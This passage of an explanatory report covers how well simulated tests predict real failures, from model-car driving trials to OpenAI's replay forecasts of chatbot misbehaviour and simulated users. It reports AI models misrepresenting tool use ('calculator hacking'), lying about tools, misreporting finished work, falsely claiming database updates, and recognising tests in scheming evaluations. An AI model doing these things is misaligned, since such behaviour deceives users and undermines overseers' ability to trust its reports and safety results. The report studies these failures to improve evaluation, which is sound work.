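For the end-to-end system, full simulation gave the opposite of the real result on both tracks, with false alarms on one and missed failures on the other. A tester therefore can't correct the results of such a simulator by assuming that it always overstates or always understates failures. The errors came mainly from the sensor data. The real car still failed on the hard track when it received simulated images, but it stopped failing when it received real images with virtual obstacles. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. The percentages are a poor guide to full-size cars because the tests used a model car and a small number of runs.

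Few studies check whether a system that passes a test in simulation also passes it in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the differences between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or what the system perceived, and 96 compared driving behavior such as speed. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as crashes, and 8 reported pass/fail results or how often the automated system disengaged. The review recommends benchmarks that pair simulated runs with physical ones and count false alarms and missed failures separately.

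Pairing can also make an imperfect simulator useful for estimating an average. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses a method called control variates, which in its simplest form is

estimate = R + β × (S_all − S_paired)

Here R is the average of a measurement over a set of real encounters, S_paired is the average over simulations of those same encounters, and S_all is the average over a much larger set of simulations. The factor β depends on how strongly the simulated and real values are correlated. Suppose the closest distance to another vehicle averages 4.0 meters on the road, 4.3 meters in simulations of the same encounters and 4.6 meters in all simulations. The sampled encounters were closer than average, so with β = 1 the estimate rises from 4.0 to 4.3 meters. The simulator's constant error of 0.3 meters cancels out because it affects both simulated averages.

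In one test at intersections, 138 real samples combined with simulation gave as precise an estimate as 807 real samples alone. The test measured distance, which had a correlation above 0.9 between simulation and reality. But crashes are so rare that a tester would struggle to collect enough pairs of real and simulated results to establish any correlation. The extra simulations must also contain the same mix of encounters as the road, which a recombined suite doesn't.

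None of these three experiments used scenarios recombined from logs. A tester could stage such a scenario on a track to learn whether the car responds as it did in simulation. But the dummy and the other cars would follow a script, so the track run wouldn't show whether real people ever behave that way together.

### Replaying conversations before a release

OpenAI has run the most thorough published check of test forecasts against an AI model's later behavior. Its method, Deployment Simulation, is the replay of real conversations described earlier, in which the new model takes over after a randomly chosen user message. It doesn't recombine anything. Williams and colleagues search the new model's replies for new kinds of misbehavior, then use a language model as a grader to count how often each known kind occurs, and this count serves as the forecast. After release, the same grader counts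 the same behaviors in real use.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing hateful content or lying about using a tool. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates, although it had improved the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

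Williams and colleagues first checked whether the forecasts correctly predicted an increase or a decrease. In 13 cases, a behavior's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI had hard prompts for that behavior. Replay got the direction right in 12 of these (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model's rate of unsafe replies to the prompts was 0.0%, so the prompts predicted no change. The gap narrows when small changes are included, with replay correct in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

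OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off from the actual rate by a factor of 1.5. This is accurate enough to separate a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000. But a developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviors, and its average score was no better. It did better on the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for 8. This advantage is of limited use because the developer doesn't know before release which rates will change.

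The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Using the previous model's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three. However, replay seems good at discovering this behavior. In a retrospective test, an automated search of replayed conversations found it in GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

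To find the source of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer the openings of its own real conversations. This made the mix of conversations correct, so any remaining difference had to come from the test environment, such as the way the pipeline ran the model or its tools. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Recombined tests also need an artificial environment, and they change the mix of conversations, so their results should be harder to convert into failure rates in real use.

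OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The forecasts also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from OpenAI's coding agent. Each replay covers only one reply, so it can't show how a user would have reacted.

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public data set. Its users agreed in 2023 and 2024 to share their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less, which is only modestly better than chance.

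In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and rates in real use. Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work, than for other behaviors. This makes sense because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

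Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often another model found anything wrong with their WildChat replies. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations. The 11 models on both lists were in nearly the same order, with 53 of the 55 pairs of models ranked the same way. Invented tests can therefore rank models much as real conversations do, even if neither gives the right failure rate. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may measure general quality instead of the serious failures Petri targets.

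### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. To see how easily a model could recognize a test, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

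Some of the traditional tests were exam questions and coding benchmarks, which the model often recognized by their format. But a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while taking one. The researchers therefore searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it believed its alignment was being tested. They found such signs in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. Because nobody had prompted the model to consider whether it was being tested, this is stronger evidence that recognition could distort safety results.

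Recombined scenarios keep some of the recorded wording, which should make them harder to recognize as tests than fully invented scenarios. But joining pieces can leave clues, such as a user who calls a contractor "Dave" in one message and "Mr. Ortiz" in the next, or who switches from careful sentences to lowercase fragments halfway through.

Even a perfectly joined scenario can give itself away by being unlikely. Suppose one in 1,000 of the conversations a model receives is a test. The combination in the payment example appears in one real conversation in 100,000, but in one test in ten because testers like it. Among conversations with that combination, the ratio of tests to real ones is then

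(0.001 × 0.1) / (0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 10

So a model given these frequencies could infer with about 91% confidence that it was in a test. Real conversations have the same problem when a tester selects them for difficulty.

Williams and colleagues measured whole replayed conversations, so the 5% figure shouldn't be applied to recombined ones. To measure how often a model recognizes recombined scenarios as tests, a tester could compare three sets of conversations: untouched recordings, recordings with one ordinary message replaced by a similar one from another user, and dangerous combinations. If the model flags the second set more often than the first, it is detecting where the messages were joined. If it flags only the dangerous combinations more often, their rarity or difficulty is the likelier cause.

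### Making simulated tools believable

A log often lacks the results of a new agent's tool calls. The tester can't safely get them by letting the unreleased agent act on live systems, because it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead have a language model write the result each call would have returned.

They tried this on about 120,000 recorded runs of a coding agent that OpenAI's employees use. A judge model saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated continuation only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator four kinds of context:

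- the original run, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

With all four additions, the judge chose the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. Each addition also helped on its own.

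The finding is impressive, but it shows that the simulated results looked real to one judge, not that they were correct. A simulator could return a plausible bank balance that is wrong by $500, and a judge who didn't know the balance would have no reason to object. In a more relevant check, GPT-5.4 continued its own recorded coding runs with simulated tools and misbehaved at rates similar to those in its real runs.

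Recombined scenarios can use some of this context. The database of past calls still works, because it shows what a contact search normally returns. The original run is less useful. It helps less when the new agent takes a very different path, as Williams and colleagues note, and a recombined scenario has several original runs that may contradict one another. If the contacts come from one log and the invoice from another, the simulator may return one account number in the first call and a different one in the third. For the payment agent, it is safer to put the chosen facts in a test database and run the real search code on it.

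### Simulated users compared with people

Tests with long conversations also need a user to reply to the agent, and testers usually simulate one with a language model. Two 2026 studies compare these simulated users with people on τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-bench customer-service tasks described earlier.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. At that upper end, testing with a simulated user understated the agent's failure rate by almost 40% (22.2% instead of 36.4%).

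The simulated users were easier to deal with than real people. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulated users. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. Simulated users also tended to give all the relevant details at once and to change course quietly when something went wrong, while people were more likely to complain.

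This matters for the payment example because the user waives confirmation out of annoyance. A simulated user who never gets annoyed will seldom waive it, so the tester will rarely see what the agent does next. Making simulated users more lifelike is also difficult. When the researchers rewrote one model's instructions to match their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale.

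The study also found that people and the benchmark's automatic check often disagreed about success. In 70.6% of the runs that the check marked as failures, the person playing the customer thought the agent had succeeded. In 33% of the runs that it marked as passes, the person thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. The check can reject a reasonable solution, while a customer can't see the database and may believe an agent that falsely claims to have updated it. A safety test should keep both results, since a user may be satisfied even after paying the wrong contractor.

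In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria worked through 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The researchers chose tasks on which the agent's success rates with a simulated user were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With people in the United States, the agent's success rate was 45.2%.

This five-point gap is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Averaged over all levels of difficulty, the error was 15.1 points. Some of this is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each. An agent with a true success rate of 30% fails all five runs about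 17% of the time, and it would then seem to do better with people even if simulated users behaved exactly like them.

That explanation doesn't account for the differences between groups of people, who all did tasks from the same set. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although there were only 22 African American Vernacular English speakers of that age. A single simulated user gives one success rate for everyone, so a developer who relies on it won't see that the agent works much worse for some customers.

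The choice of simulated user also affects the score. Seshadri and colleagues tested the same agent on all 115 retail tasks and got success rates between 67.0% and 75.9%, depending on which model played the customer. A developer who switches to a new simulated user between two versions of an agent could easily mistake the effect of the switch for an improvement in the agent.

Both studies compared simulated users with people, but those people were playing a role, and real customers with their own money at stake may be even less patient. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit whose automatic realism score instead uses a language model to judge whether each message fits the simulated user's assigned profile, goal and knowledge. A simulated user can follow those instructions perfectly and still be much more patient than real customers. The toolkit also counts the distinct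 failures that its simulated users expose, which is a sensible measure when the aim is to find failures.

### Using replay and recombination together

The evidence suggests giving each kind of test a different job.

| Test | Well suited to | Poorly suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Recombined scenarios | Finding failures that need an unusual combination | Estimating how often those failures will occur |
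| Replay of real recordings | Estimating the rates of fairly common failures | Very rare failures, and people's reactions to a new system |
| Simulated users | Comparing many agents cheaply in long conversations | Failures that depend on vague, impatient or unusual users |
| Track tests and trials with people | Checking whether simulated results hold up | Covering large numbers of scenarios |

Replay and recombination work best when both use the same log. Suppose the payment agent's developer has a million recorded conversations. In 40 of them, the user waives confirmation and the contractor's name matches two contacts. In 2 of those 40, the account number is also out of date. If the agent mishandles this combination 30% of the time, replaying the entire log once will probably not reveal the problem. The agent has a 49% chance of getting both conversations right, and a single failure would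 be easy to dismiss.

Recombination provides more cases. The tester takes the other 38 conversations, replaces the current account number with an outdated one and runs the agent several times on each. The users' words don't change, so there are few edits for a model to detect. The tester also runs the 38 conversations unaltered. If the agent fails in 30% of the altered runs and 3% of the unaltered ones, the outdated number causes most of the failures in the altered runs.

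The exposure in the log is two conversations in a million. Multiplying this by the 30% failure rate gives about 0.6 wrong payments per million conversations, well below the rate of one in 200,000 that OpenAI gives as the limit for its replay method. The estimate is rough because it depends on only two recorded conversations, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 2 per million. As with the flooded lane and the dead traffic light, narrowing that range requires searching more recordings rather than running more tests.

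Before releasing the agent, the developer should record the expected rate of each known failure, including those found by recombination, and then count the same failures in real use. If wrong payments are ten times as common as forecast, the developer can replay the conversations in which they occurred to look for the cause. The agent may fail more often than the tests suggested when it meets the combination of behaviors that led to those payments, which a tester can address with better scenarios. Users may also produce that combination more often than the old log showed, in which case the developer needs a newer log.
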